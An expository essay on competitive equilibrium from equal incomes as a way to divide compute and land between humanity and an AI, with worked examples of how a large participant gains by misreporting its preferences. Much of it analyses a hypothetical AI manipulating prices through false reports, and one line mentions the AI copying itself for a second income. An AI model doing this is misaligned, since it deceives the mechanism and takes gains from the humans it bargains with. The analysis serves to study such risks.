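# Market power in equal-income markets between humans and AI

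## Equal-income markets and the assumption that nobody moves prices

An equal-income market is a procedure for dividing a stock of goods among participants who have equal claims to it. Every participant receives the same budget, and an organiser searches for prices at which the participants, each buying the bundle it likes best, together demand exactly the available stock. Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or CEEI. Hal Varian showed in 1974 that, under a few conditions, this outcome is efficient and no participant prefers another's bundle to its own. Philosophers of justice took up the idea a few years later, and researchers at Google DeepMind have since suggested a similar procedure for allocating computing power and other scarce resources among AI agents.

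Varian's result depends on price-taking, which means that each participant chooses the best bundle it can afford as if its choice had no effect on prices. One shopper among a million does have almost no effect. But a negotiated division of resources between humanity and a single powerful AI would resemble a market with two participants, each holding half the money, and there each participant's choices would affect prices. A participant that can change prices to its own advantage has market power, and an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, might have a great deal of it.

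### How the procedure runs

The market has n participants and a fixed stock of divisible goods, with one unit of each. The unit is a convention, so one unit of land can be all the land there is. Participants can't buy more of the goods elsewhere or bring in money from outside.

The organiser gives each participant a budget of 1, in tokens that are worthless once the market closes. Each participant then reports its preferences. These reports can be very simple. For example, Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things like family heirlooms, asks each user to spread 100 points over the goods. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) notes that thousands of visitors a month use sites of this kind.

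The organiser then searches for prices. For any trial list of prices, it can use the reports to work out which bundle each participant would buy with its budget of 1, and add up those bundles. A good's price is too low if total demand exceeds the stock, and too high if some of the good is left over. Market-clearing prices are those at which total demand equals the stock of every good. At these prices, the participants spend n tokens in total and buy everything, so the whole stock costs n. Each participant then receives the bundle the organiser worked out for it at these prices.

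Since the whole stock costs n, an equal share, which is 1/n of every good, costs 1. The organiser could therefore skip the tokens, give every participant an equal share and let them trade at market-clearing prices, and the outcome would be the same. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007), a survey of the field, defines the rule in this second way. Computer scientists usually prefer the token version because it is a special case of the Fisher market, in which buyers with fixed budgets, equal or not, bid for a fixed stock of divisible goods and have no other use for their money.

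Varian's theorem concerns what participants really want, but the organiser sees only what they report. Participants who take prices as given have no reason to misreport, because a truthful report gets them the bundle they like best at the resulting prices. A participant that considers its own effect on prices can sometimes gain by misreporting. Equal-income markets are therefore not strategyproof, a term for rules under which no participant can ever gain by misreporting.

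### What Varian proved

An allocation is envy-free if no participant prefers another participant's bundle to its own. Each participant judges the bundles by its own preferences, so the test doesn't depend on feelings of envy or on comparing one participant's happiness with another's, which is useful when one of them is an AI. An allocation is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if no other allocation makes someone better off without making someone else worse off.

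Envy-freeness and efficiency are each easy to get alone. Equal shares are envy-free because all the bundles are identical, but they usually leave trades that would help both sides. Giving everything to one participant is efficient because any change would hurt that participant, but all the others would be envious. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) uses the equal-income market to get both. If preferences are continuous and convex, and more is always better, then market-clearing prices exist when everyone has the same income, and the resulting allocation is both envy-free and efficient. Convexity means roughly that a participant indifferent between two bundles likes a mixture of them at least as well as either.

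Convexity ensures that the prices exist, and it cannot simply be dropped. Suppose two participants divide 4 units of compute (computing power) and 2 units of land, and each values a bundle by the larger of its two amounts, perhaps because each must commit to one line of work. Their preferences are identical, so an envy-free division has to give them equal utility, which cannexceed 2. Yet giving all the compute to one and all the land to the other yields utilities of 4 and 2, which is better for the first participant and no worse for the second. Every envy-free division of this stock is therefore inefficient, so no equal-income market can produce a division that is both envy-free and efficient.

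Production is a second limit. Thomson points out that when participants also work and differ in productivity, allocations that are both envy-free and efficient may not exist, even under very standard assumptions. A human and an advanced AI could differ enormously in productivity. The theorem therefore applies most safely to dividing things that already exist, such as land, energy or chips. It does not automatically extend to a bargain that also settles who does what work.

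### The two halves of the proof

The market-clearing prices are p, and participant i ends up with the bundle x_i. By construction, x_i is the best bundle for i among those that cost at most 1.

No participant i envies another participant j. Both have a budget of 1, so j's bundle x_j costs at most 1 and i could have bought it. Since i chose x_i, i likes it at least as much as x_j. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give the reason as "because I can afford both". An equal share, 1/n of everything, costs exactly 1, so i could have bought that too and must be at least as well off with x_i.

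The argument assumes price-taking when it claims that x_i is best for i at the prices p. A participant that accounts for its own influence on prices compares whole outcomes, each with its own prices, and the outcome it steers towards may not contain its best bundle at the resulting prices. But the argument applies to each participant separately. To show that i envies nobody, we only need i to have chosen its best bundle at p and j to have stayed within its budget, however j chose its bundle.

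Efficiency follows from the first welfare theorem, a general result about competitive markets, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose another division of the same stock gives every participant i a bundle y_i that it likes at least as much as x_i, and gives one participant, k, a bundle y_k that it strictly prefers to x_k.

Then y_k must cost more than 1, or k would have bought it. Every other y_i must cost at least 1. If it cost less, i could have bought it with tokens to spare, and since more is always better, those tokens would have bought something that i liked even more, hence something better than x_i. Adding up over all participants:

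p·y_1 + p·y_2 + … + p·y_n > n

But the bundles y_1 to y_n together make up the same stock, which costs exactly n. Their total cost cannot be both n and more than n, so no such division exists.

The efficiency argument doesn't require equal budgets; it holds for any budgets. It depends more on price-taking than the envy argument did, because the sum needs every participant to have chosen its best bundle at p. If even one has not, a bundle it would prefer may well cost 1 or less, so its term in the sum can drop below 1 and the contradiction disappears. The outcome could still be efficient, but nothing would guarantee it.

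### One human, one AI, two goods

A small example makes the quantities concrete. One human and one AI divide one unit of compute and one unit of land, each with an income of 1. The human cares mostly about land and the AI mostly about compute:

human's utility = compute^0.2 × land^0.8

AI's utility = compute^0.8 × land^0.2

Economists call utilities of this form Cobb-Douglas, and the exponents give the share of income to spend on each good. Whatever the prices, the human does best by spending 0.2 of its income on compute and 0.8 on land, and the AI does best with the opposite split.

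If both report truthfully, total spending on compute is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. There is one unit of compute, so its market-clearing price is 1. The same calculation gives a price of 1 for land. The AI buys 0.8 of the compute and 0.2 of the land, and the human buys the rest.

| | Compute | Land | Utility of own bundle | Utility of an equal share | Utility it would get from the other's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
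| Human | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.606 | 0.5 | 0.264 |
| AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.606 | 0.5 | 0.264 |

Neither side comes close to envying the other. The outcome is also efficient because, at these bundles, both the human and the AI are indifferent to swapping a small amount of compute for the same amount of land, so no remaining trade would help both. The difference between 0.606 and 0.5 is each side's gains from trade, or how much more it values its market bundle than an equal share.

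Bogomolnaia and Moulin recall from earlier work that, when preferences are homothetic, the equal-income market allocation maximises the product of participants' utilities. Preferences are homothetic if scaling two bundles by the same factor never changes which one a participant prefers, and Cobb-Douglas preferences meet this condition. Maximising the product here gives the AI 0.8 of the compute and 0.2 of the land, which independently confirms the earlier numbers. With homothetic preferences, each participant's utility is also unique. In general, an equal-income market can have several sets of market-clearing prices that favour different participants, and the organiser then needs a further rule for choosing among them.

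Efficiency and envy-freeness alone would allow many other divisions. If the human gets 0.25 of the compute and about 0.842 of the land, and the AI gets the rest, the human's utility rises to about 0.66 and the AI's falls to about 0.55. This division is still efficient and envy-free, and both sides still do better than with an equal share. An allocation can therefore shift somewhat in one side's favour and still pass both tests, so finding out whether an AI has profited from moving prices also requires looking at the gains from trade.

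The market does not guarantee equal gains. The gains in the example are equal because the example is symmetric. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give a case with three goods and four participants, where three of the participants each want a different single good and the fourth values all three equally. The market-clearing price of each good is 4/3. Each specialist buys three quarters of its favourite good, which is three times its equal share of that good. The fourth participant gets a quarter of every good, which is exactly its equal share, so it gains nothing. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept as a valid objection that the rule does not reward flexible tastes, but they defend the rule on other grounds. A participant can thus gain nothing from trade even when everybody is truthful, so this outcome is not by itself evidence of market power.

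In the two-good example, the AI's report affects prices. If the AI reports that it would spend a share a of its income on compute, total spending on compute is a + 0.2. This is also the price of compute, and the price of land is 2 minus that amount. If the AI shifts a tenth of its income from compute to land, the price of compute falls from 1 to 0.9 and the price of land rises to 1.1. A truthful human buys 0.2 divided by the price of compute and 0.8 divided by the price of land. As prices vary, these bundles trace out the human's offer curve, the set of bundles that a price-taking participant would choose at different prices. An AI that takes prices as given ignores its effect on prices and on the human's purchases and reports 0.8, but the procedure doesn't require it to do so.

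### From no envy to Dworkin's auction

Thomson traces the no-envy test to a few pages that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen published in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, and credits Duncan Foley with making it known in 1967. Serge-Christophe Kolm developed the geometry of envy-free allocations in a 1972 book. In 1974, Varian linked the test to markets with equal incomes, which provided a procedure for reaching an envy-free and efficient allocation in a wide class of cases.

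Other mechanisms can also reach envy-free and efficient allocations. One argument for the market, which Thomson reports from work by Calsamiglia and Kirman, is that it is the only one of these mechanisms that works with the smallest possible messages between participants and organiser. Thomson's survey leaves strategic behaviour to others. Much of the fairness literature also sets it aside and examines what is fair given true preferences.

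In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin turned the idea into a theory of equality. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who agree that nobody has a prior right to anything on it. They divide clamshells equally to use as money. An auctioneer lists the island's resources, proposes prices, and adjusts them until every lot sells and the market clears. The result has to pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that no survivor prefer anyone else's bundle to their own. The clamshells are the tokens of an equal-income market. The *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian on Dworkin describes Dworkin's ideal as relying heavily on the work of Foley and Varian.

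In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the auction to AI. They expect large numbers of AI agents to trade on people's behalf, and they worry that people with better agents will get better deals. They suggest giving every user the same initial amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, proprietary datasets, specialised tools and priority slots for running tasks, perhaps with human approval for the larger bids. If the auction works, no user would prefer another user's resources and unspent currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets may not be enough, since more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They also acknowledge that people without an agent would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

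### Delegates and claimants

In this proposal, agents act as delegates of humans. Each agent spends its user's currency on that user's goals, and the envy that matters is ultimately the user's. In a compact between humanity and an independent AI, the AI would be a claimant in its own right, with a budget for its own ends and preferences that count in both of Varian's tests. If it shifted prices in its favour, it would keep the gain and humanity would bear the loss, whereas a delegate that shifts prices benefits some human at the expense of other humans. Price-taking is usually defended on the grounds that every participant is small, which may hold in a market with millions of users and one budget each but not in a compact with two parties.

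The distinction also matters for efficiency, since whether an allocation is efficient depends on whose welfare counts. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) makes this explicit. It restates the first welfare theorem for economies that contain advanced AI and sorts artificial systems into four classes. In the model, tools and delegates have no welfare. "Agents" do because they function as self-directed economic decision-makers, and "welfare subjects" do because they are, for instance, sentient. Someone has to assign a system's status before exchange begins, and acting autonomously is not enough for its welfare to count. A compact like the one described above assigns that status when it grants the AI an income.

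With the list fixed, Perrier proves that a competitive equilibrium is efficient if seven conditions hold. One is that no participant can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without compensation or some form of governance. Another is that buyers can verify what they are buying, and the sixth is that every participant is a price-taker. The proof applies the earlier budget argument to a longer list of goods that includes certain rights, so the result is best read as a checklist of what has to be true. Perrier lists failure of price-taking among the things that can go wrong, then works through unfaithful delegates, manipulation of preferences and failures of verification, but does not estimate the damage when a participant moves prices.

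Suppose a delegate spends its principal's budget to maximise an objective that differs from the principal's welfare. Perrier shows that, under some regularity conditions and with the objective and welfare measured on a common scale, the principal loses at most twice the largest gap between them over the bundles the budget can buy. The bound assumes fixed prices, so it covers the loss from the delegate's differing objective but not any effect of its choices on the market.

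A companion paper, Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), covers the converse result, the second welfare theorem. In its classical form, the theorem is that if preferences and technology are convex, any efficient allocation can be the outcome of a competitive market after a suitable redistribution of endowments. It is the usual reason for thinking that a society can settle on a fair distribution first and leave the rest to trade. Perrier gives seven conditions that the standard argument needs when some participants are superintelligent. One is that nobody reshapes another participant's preferences between the transfers and the start of trade. Another is that self-modification, copying and merging are irrelevant to the allocation, priced or governed by rules, since otherwise the list of participants may change after budgets are assigned. Price-taking is part of the definition of a supported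 allocation rather than one of the seven conditions. Under that definition, every participant whose welfare counts already holds its best bundle at prices it treats as fixed.

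## How one large participant profits by misreporting what it wants

A participant large enough to affect market-clearing prices can move them by changing what it reports on the organiser's form. Safra (1983), in *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games*, credits Leonid Hurwicz with opening this subject in 1972 by proving that a consumer in a competitive market can gain, judged by its true preferences, by misstating them. Hurwicz's 1972 work also introduced incentive compatibility, which then meant roughly what strategyproofness means here. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts his theorem that no incentive-compatible rule for a standard exchange economy can guarantee both efficiency and that nobody is worse off for taking part.

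Thomson (1979) points out in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games* that preferences are the easiest thing to misreport because nobody can observe them directly. An auditor can count chips or measure land, but a false report about preferences goes undetected as long as it fits what others already know about the participant. In the two-good example, an AI that understates how much it wants compute sends the same report as an honest AI that wants compute less.

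### Picking a point on the human's offer curve

Suppose the human reports truthfully. The AI first works out the human's offer curve, which in the two-good example depends only on the share of income the human spends on compute, 0.2. If the market clears at a given point on the curve, the AI receives what the human leaves. The AI then picks the point whose remainder is best by its true preferences.

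The AI then needs a report that leads the organiser to the chosen point. Such a report always exists if the human's demand at that point doesn't exceed the stock of either good. The whole stock costs 2 tokens and the human spends exactly 1, so the remainder costs 1, which is the AI's budget. The AI only has to report preferences under which this remainder is the best bundle 1 token can buy. Crudely, it could claim that a unit of each good is worth its price, which makes every bundle costing 1 token equally valuable.

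*Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a buyer who gains by misreporting its values. The buyers have linear utilities, meaning that an extra unit of a good is worth the same however much of it the buyer already has. Two buyers have 10 tokens each. The first values all of good A at 10 and all of good B at 3, and the second values A at 3 and B at 10. If both report honestly, each good costs 10 and each buyer gets all of its favourite, for a utility of 10. If the first buyer instead claims to value A at 5 and B at 15, the prices become 5 and 15. It still gets all of A, now for 5 tokens, and spends the other 5 on a third of B. Its true utility rises to 11, while the second buyer gets two thirds of B and its utility falls to 6.67.

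A monopolist solves the same problem when it studies its customers' demand and picks the most profitable price. The AI influences prices through its answers to a questionnaire, which the organiser uses to search for prices, rather than by announcing a price itself. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, describe the participant's gain as what it can achieve by "acting monopolistically", and note that reporting one's competitive demand is generally not the best reply when everyone else reports theirs.

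### The two-good example worked through

Let the AI report a spending share of b on compute instead of its true 0.8. At the resulting prices, b + 0.2 for compute and 1.8 − b for land, it receives

compute = b/(b + 0.2), land = (1 − b)/(1.8 − b)

and its true utility is the first amount to the power 0.8 times the second to the power 0.2. Raising b brings more compute and less land. The best report is the one at which the proportional gain in utility from a little more compute equals the proportional loss from a little less land:

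0.16/[b(b + 0.2)] = 0.16/[(1 − b)(1.8 − b)]

Cross-multiplying gives b² + 0.2b = 1.8 − 2.8b + b². The squares cancel, leaving 3b = 1.8, so the AI's best report is b = 0.6.

| Reported share on compute | Price of compute | Price of land | AI's compute and land | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.778, 0.273 | 0.631 | 0.574 |
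| 0.6 (best) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.750, 0.333 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.714, 0.385 | 0.631 | 0.528 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.667, 0.429 | 0.610 | 0.513 |

When the AI submits the report that benefits it most, the human receives 0.25 of the compute and 0.667 of the land. Compared with reporting truthfully, the AI gives up a twentieth of the compute and gains more than an eighth of the land.

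The comparison with a monopolist is easiest to see when both sides start with an equal share and trade. The AI sells land to the human for compute. When it is honest, it sells 0.3 of the land for 0.3 of the compute. When it reports 0.6, it sells only 0.167 of the land but receives 0.25 of the compute, which raises the price from 1 to 1.5 units of compute per unit of land. At that point, the AI would still benefit from selling a little more land at any price above about 0.56, and the human would give 1.5, so a price-taking seller would keep selling. The AI stops because selling more would lower the price of all the land it sells.

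Even a tiny misreport can raise the AI's utility. At honest prices the AI already has the best bundle that 1 token can buy, so a slightly different bundle is almost as good. But if it reports 0.79 instead of 0.8, the bundle that used to cost 1 token costs 0.994. The AI can spend the 0.006 it saves, which raises its utility by about 0.6%. A participant that buys more than an equal share of some good can usually gain from a similar small misreport, because it benefits when that good gets cheaper.

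### How much a false report can gain

Misreporting raises the AI's utility in the example by 5.2%. Because utility here scales with the bundle, that is worth as much to the AI as 5.2% more of everything it would get by reporting honestly. Its gains from trade, meaning its utility above the 0.5 it would get from an equal share, rise from 0.106 to 0.138, or about 30%.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, ask how much worse it can get. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a participant can multiply its utility by misreporting, taken over every possible combination of preferences and budgets on the other side. In Fisher markets they prove that:

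- the ratio is at most 2 if goods are gross substitutes for every buyer, meaning that a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another. This covers linear utilities.
- it is at most e^(1/e), or about 1.445, for Cobb-Douglas utilities.
- it is below 2 for Leontief utilities, where a buyer needs the goods in fixed proportions.

Each bound is tight, in the sense that some markets come arbitrarily close to it.

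The proof of the first bound values all goods at the honest prices. Because the goods are substitutes, the other buyers spend at least as much as before on the goods that the false report makes cheaper, so the misreporting buyer's holdings of these goods are worth no more than before. The buyer can spend at most its budget on the remaining goods, which were no more expensive at the honest prices. Its new bundle is therefore worth at most one budget more than the honest one. Each further token adds no more utility than the earlier ones did, so this extra budget can at most double the buyer's honest utility. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) extends this argument to groups and finds that colluders who split the gain equally also cannot more than double their utilities.

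In the worst-case examples that Chen and colleagues use to show that their bound is tight, the misreporting buyer has a tiny share of the money. In the Cobb-Douglas example, a poor buyer truly wants to spend 37% of its budget on a good that a much richer buyer also wants, and 63% on a good that the richer buyer hardly wants. The poor buyer can get nearly all of the second good for very little money, so it claims to care almost exclusively about the first. It then buys about 2.7 times as much of the first good and still gets nearly all of the second. It has market power despite its small budget because it is almost the only customer for the second good.

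For gross substitutes with utilities that scale with the bundle, Chen and colleagues prove a tighter bound: misreporting can multiply a buyer's utility by at most 2 minus the buyer's share of all the money. An AI with half the money can therefore gain at most 50%. Chen and colleagues explain that a buyer with a large budget already does well and has less room to improve.

A simple linear case shows that it can come close to this. Suppose the human wants only compute, and the AI values the two goods almost equally but slightly prefers land. An honest AI gets all the land and no compute, which it values at about half of the total stock. If it claims to want almost nothing but compute, it still gets all the land, now nearly free, and its budget also buys almost half of the compute. It values this bundle at about three quarters of the stock, or 1.5 times the honest result. With Cobb-Douglas preferences,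 the same misreport gains the AI less, but still more than the 5.2% in the running example. If the human wants only compute and the AI would honestly spend 30% of its income on it, claiming to want almost only compute raises the AI's utility by about 26%.

Misreporting hurts the human more when both buyers need goods in fixed proportions. Suppose the AI needs two units of compute for every unit of land and the human needs the reverse. If both report honestly, each gets two thirds of the good it needs more of and one third of the other. Chen and colleagues show that the best false report in a two-buyer Leontief market reduces the other buyer's utility to the lowest it can have in any market equilibrium. Here the AI claims to need three units of compute for every two of land. The price of compute falls to zero, so the human spends its entire income on half of the land and gets a quarter of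 the compute for free. The human is no better off than with an equal share of both goods, so it has lost all its gains from trade, while the AI's utility has risen by only 12.5%. Because an incentive ratio measures only the misreporting buyer's gain, it can be small even when the other buyer loses all its gains from trade.

Outside these families of utilities, the ratio can be unbounded. Chen and colleagues give an example with a piecewise-linear utility in which a buyer's possible gain grows without limit as its budget shrinks. This can't happen between two participants with equal incomes if utility is concave and an empty bundle is worth zero. An honest participant always gets at least the value of half of everything, which is at least half the value of everything, so no false report can more than double its utility.

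### When participants bring their own goods

Polak (2018), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, finds that the ratio is unbounded for linear, Leontief and Cobb-Douglas utilities if participants instead trade goods they already own.

In the Cobb-Douglas example, the first participant owns all of good A and wants to spend equally on both goods. The second owns all of good B and wants almost only B. If both report honestly, the first ends up with half of A and very little of B. If the first claims to want only A, the price of B falls to zero, the second participant's possessions become worthless, and the first ends up with everything.

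The other two examples are weaker evidence of market power. In the linear example, the second participant doesn't care about any good, and Polak concedes that the result may have more to do with which equilibrium is selected than with strategy. In the Leontief example, the "untruthful" report is identical to the truthful one, so the whole gain comes from comparing a bad equilibrium with a good one in the same market.

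Polak then requires that everyone own a little of every good and that somebody want each good. This brings the Cobb-Douglas results back under control:

| Utilities | Fisher market | Trading one's own goods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Unbounded |
| Leontief | 2 | Unbounded |
| Cobb-Douglas, no restriction on ownership | 1.445 | Unbounded |
| Cobb-Douglas, two goods, everyone owns some of each | 1.445 | 1.445 |
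| Cobb-Douglas, three or more goods, everyone owns some of each | 1.445 | At most the number of goods |

The last bound may be generous. Polak's own three-good example reaches about 1.50.

An equal-income market counts as a Fisher market even when the organiser hands out equal shares of the goods instead of tokens. An equal share is worth 1 at any market-clearing prices, so a false report by the AI can raise the prices the human pays but can't reduce the human's income. A compact that started from what humans and the AI already owned would lack this protection, and an AI that could make human possessions worthless might gain far more than the bounds for equal incomes allow.

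### Manipulations that are easy to find

Incentive ratios measure the gain from the best possible misreport without accounting for how hard that misreport is to find. *(Any selection of) the egalitarian Walrasian rule is subject to obvious manipulations* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2025) studies misreports that are easy to find, using a concept that Troyan and Morrill introduced in 2020. The concept applies to a participant that knows the range of outcomes each report could lead to but can't work out how its report interacts with the others' reports. A profitable misreport is an obvious manipulation if its best possible outcome is better than the best from honest reporting, or if its worst possible outcome is better than the worst from honest reporting.

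One example has two participants and two goods, with linear utilities. The first participant values all of good A at 0.45 and all of good B at 0.55. It considers claiming that A is worth 0.9 and B 0.1.

| Report on good A | Worst true utility | Best true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 (false) | 0.45 | 0.75 |

An honest report gets the participant at most 0.55, the value of all of B. The false report gets it 0.75 if the other participant values A even more highly than 0.9. It then receives all of B and four ninths of A, because the organiser believes that B alone would be poor compensation. But if the other participant prefers B or is indifferent, the organiser acts on the false report and gives it only A, which is worth 0.45.

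Bardier and colleagues prove that this holds for almost all linear preferences and any number of participants. A participant that values every good at least a little has an obvious manipulation, which is to exaggerate its interest in the good it likes least. Honest reporting can at best get it all the other goods, but if everybody else wants only its least favorite, exaggerating can also get it part of that one.

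The manipulation always passes the best-case test but never the worst-case one. An honest participant is guaranteed a bundle it values at least as much as an equal share. No false report can guarantee more, because all the other participants might share the misreporter's true tastes. Each of them would then get at least the value of an equal share, leaving the misreporter with no more than that. The manipulation is therefore "obvious" in the sense that its possible gain is easy to see, but the gamble may well lose. People dividing an estate on a points-based website can spot that gain as readily as an AI can. A participant that knows the others' preferences can misreport without gambling.

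### What size contributes and what intelligence contributes

If nine identical humans, each with an income of 1, replace the single human in the two-good example, the AI's best report moves to about 0.745, close to the true 0.8, and its gain falls from 5.2% to 0.7%. With 99 humans, the gain is about 0.01%. The AI has the same computing ability and perfect knowledge of the market in all three cases, so the smaller gain is due to its smaller share of the market.

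Having half the money gives the AI power over prices, but it has to know the human's demand to use that power profitably. Suppose the AI still has half the money but wrongly believes that the human prefers land, when the human actually shares its tastes and would spend 0.8 on compute. The AI's best report is now the honest one, which gives it 0.5. If it acts on its mistaken belief and reports 0.6, it gets 0.468, which is less than an equal share is worth.

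The AI doesn't have to know the human's preferences precisely. If the human is as the example describes, the AI does better with any report between about 0.39 and 0.8 than with an honest one, and a report of 0.7 already gives it more than three quarters of the possible gain. Given that the human has Cobb-Douglas preferences, one of the human's past purchases at known prices would reveal the 0.2. In a market that runs repeatedly, the AI could manage without any model of the human. Thomson expects real manipulation to be mostly local experiments, in which participants who know little about each other try small changes to their reports and see what happens.

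Some researchers worry less about misreporting because it is difficult to do well. *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024) considers buyers who divide their budgets among sellers without knowing how other buyers divide theirs. Exact optimisation is impractical for these buyers because they can only learn by trying different divisions, while the others may be changing theirs too. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that their bounds assume full information and perfect calculation, and that the effort of finding a profitable misreport will keep rational people honest. This argument is reasonable for people on a website, but much weaker for an AI that can predict human demand well and calculate with little effort. A buyer also has little need for the exact optimum when a rough guess gets most of the gain.

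Their simulations have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues drew random preferences and budgets for markets with 10, 20 or 30 buyers and between 10 and 100 goods, then tried 1,000 random misreports for one buyer in each market. The best misreport raised the buyer's utility by at most 15%, and sometimes none helped. These simulations tested blind guessing in medium-sized markets, not a participant that has half the money and calculates its report.

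In a compact between two parties with equal incomes, neither side has an advantage in size. If the human knew the AI's tastes, it too could misreport, giving a share of 0.6 on land instead of 0.8 and raising its own utility to 0.638 at the AI's expense. The manipulation is one-sided only if the AI can predict what humans will buy and humans can't predict the AI's purchases. An AI could learn a lot about human demand from records of past purchases, while humans might have little to go on besides the AI's own report.

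## What the truthful side keeps and what it loses

When the AI in the two-good example reports 0.6 instead of its true 0.8, a truthful human ends up with 0.25 of the compute and 0.667 of the land. The human loses part of the gains from trade it would have had with an honest AI, and the market outcome is no longer guaranteed to be efficient. But the human still prefers its bundle to an equal share and to the AI's bundle, and no false report by the AI could make the human prefer either of those to its own.

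### The floor under a truthful participant

The earlier no-envy argument holds for a truthful human at any market-clearing prices, whatever the AI reported. An equal share costs 1 and the AI's bundle costs at most 1, so the human could have afforded either. The human therefore never does worse than an equal share and never envies the AI, even without detecting the false report or knowing anything about the AI.

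| AI's report | Human's utility | Human's utility from the AI's bundle | AI's utility | AI's utility from the human's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 0.606 | 0.264 | 0.606 | 0.264 |
| 0.6 (best for the AI) | 0.548 | 0.392 | 0.638 | 0.304 |
| 0.2 (copies the human) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.523 | 0 | 0 | 0.850 |

The human's utility is lowest, at exactly 0.5, when the AI copies the human's report. The two then compete for the same goods, and each gets half of everything. If the AI claims even less interest in compute, compute becomes so cheap that the human does better again, while the AI's own utility falls sharply.

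The same reasoning applies to groups in a larger market. Thomson describes a stricter test, proposed by Zhou in 1992, under which each participant must like its own bundle at least as much as the average bundle of any group of others. If each bundle in the group costs at most 1, so does their average. A truthful participant could therefore have afforded that average, so it likes its own bundle at least as much.

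### Why the AI does not envy the human

The proof above doesn't cover the AI, whose bundle is not the best one it could buy at the final prices. A different argument covers the AI when there are only two participants and both have strictly convex preferences, meaning that each always prefers a mixture of two different bundles to the worse of the two.

An AI that picks its best report never prefers the human's bundle to its own. If it copied the human's report, the organiser would face two identical participants and give each an equal share. The AI's best report therefore does at least as well as an equal share. The two bundles add up to the whole stock, so a half-and-half mixture of them is an equal share. If the AI preferred the human's bundle to its own, it would also prefer this mixture to its own bundle. It would then have done better by copying the human, so its report would not have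 been its best.

An AI that misjudges the human can still end up envious. In the earlier case where the AI wrongly believes that the human prefers land, the AI values its own bundle at 0.468 and the human's at 0.513. The argument also fails with three or more participants, because a mixture of two bundles is no longer an equal share. The truthful human's guarantees hold in both cases.

For two parties with convex preferences, the floor is a stronger guarantee than the absence of envy. Suppose two people both want compute and land in equal amounts, and one has 0.9 of the compute and 0.1 of the land while the other has the rest. Neither envies the other, yet both would much prefer an equal share. Thomson notes that with more than two participants the floor no longer rules out envy, so the two guarantees have to be checked separately.

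### A trade that both sides would accept

When the AI reports honestly, the human values their bundle 21% more than an equal share. The AI's best false report cuts this gain to about 10%, so the human loses more than half of their gains from trade.

Some of this loss benefits nobody. At the manipulated division, for small trades, the AI would give up to 1.78 units of land for a unit of compute, and the human would accept anything above 0.67. If the AI gave the human 0.05 of the land in exchange for 0.05 of the compute, the AI's utility would rise from 0.638 to 0.650 and the human's from 0.548 to 0.555.

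This trade also shows where the usual proof of efficiency fails. The proof requires every bundle that a participant prefers to its own to cost more than 1. At the manipulated prices, the human's improved bundle costs 1.02, but the AI's costs only 0.98. Together they cost 2, the same as the whole stock, so the proof reaches no contradiction.

An organiser who knew both sides' true preferences could have given the AI its 0.638 and still left the human with 0.574. Of the 0.058 that the human loses, about 0.032 is therefore needed to make the AI better off, and the other 0.026 is waste. Manipulation doesn't always cause waste. In the earlier example with linear utilities, the false report only moves goods from one buyer to the other. The buyer who misreports ends up with all of good A and a third of good B, and no further trade would help both buyers.

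The two sides could try to recover the waste by trading again after the market closes. Both would still be better off than with an equal share, so with two parties neither would envy the other. But if the AI could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could raise its utility to about 0.662 and leave the human at 0.548, with no gain from the second round. With three or more participants, later trades can also create envy. Thomson reports examples by Kolm and by Feldman and Kirman in which participants start with equal shares, trade voluntarily, and end with one envying another.

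### What the guarantees depend on

The short proof relies on both sides having the same budget. If the AI had 2 tokens and the human had 1, the human would be guaranteed only a bundle as good as a third of everything. In the two-good example, the human would get 0.466 even if both sides were honest, less than the value of an equal share. An AI that registered a copy of itself to get a second income would lower the human's guarantee in the same way.

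Both sides must also pay the same prices. If the AI gets a private discount, its bundle may cost more than 1 at the prices the human pays, and the human may envy it. Thomson points out that real buyers often face quantity discounts, purchase limits and taxes that vary with the amount bought. If the same discounts are open to everyone, the human still chooses from the same set of bundles as the AI and so doesn't envy it. But an equal share may not be in that set, because a buyer may have to buy a lot of one good to get the low price.

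The guarantees cover only what the market divides. If the AI already owns another unit of land elsewhere, it doesn't need to buy any and spends its whole income on compute. The human gets all the land in the division and a sixth of the compute, for a utility of 0.70. This is far above an equal share of what the market divided, but the human would get a utility of 0.96 from everything the AI now holds. And if participants trade goods they already own instead of dividing a common stock, an equal share may cost more than the human has.

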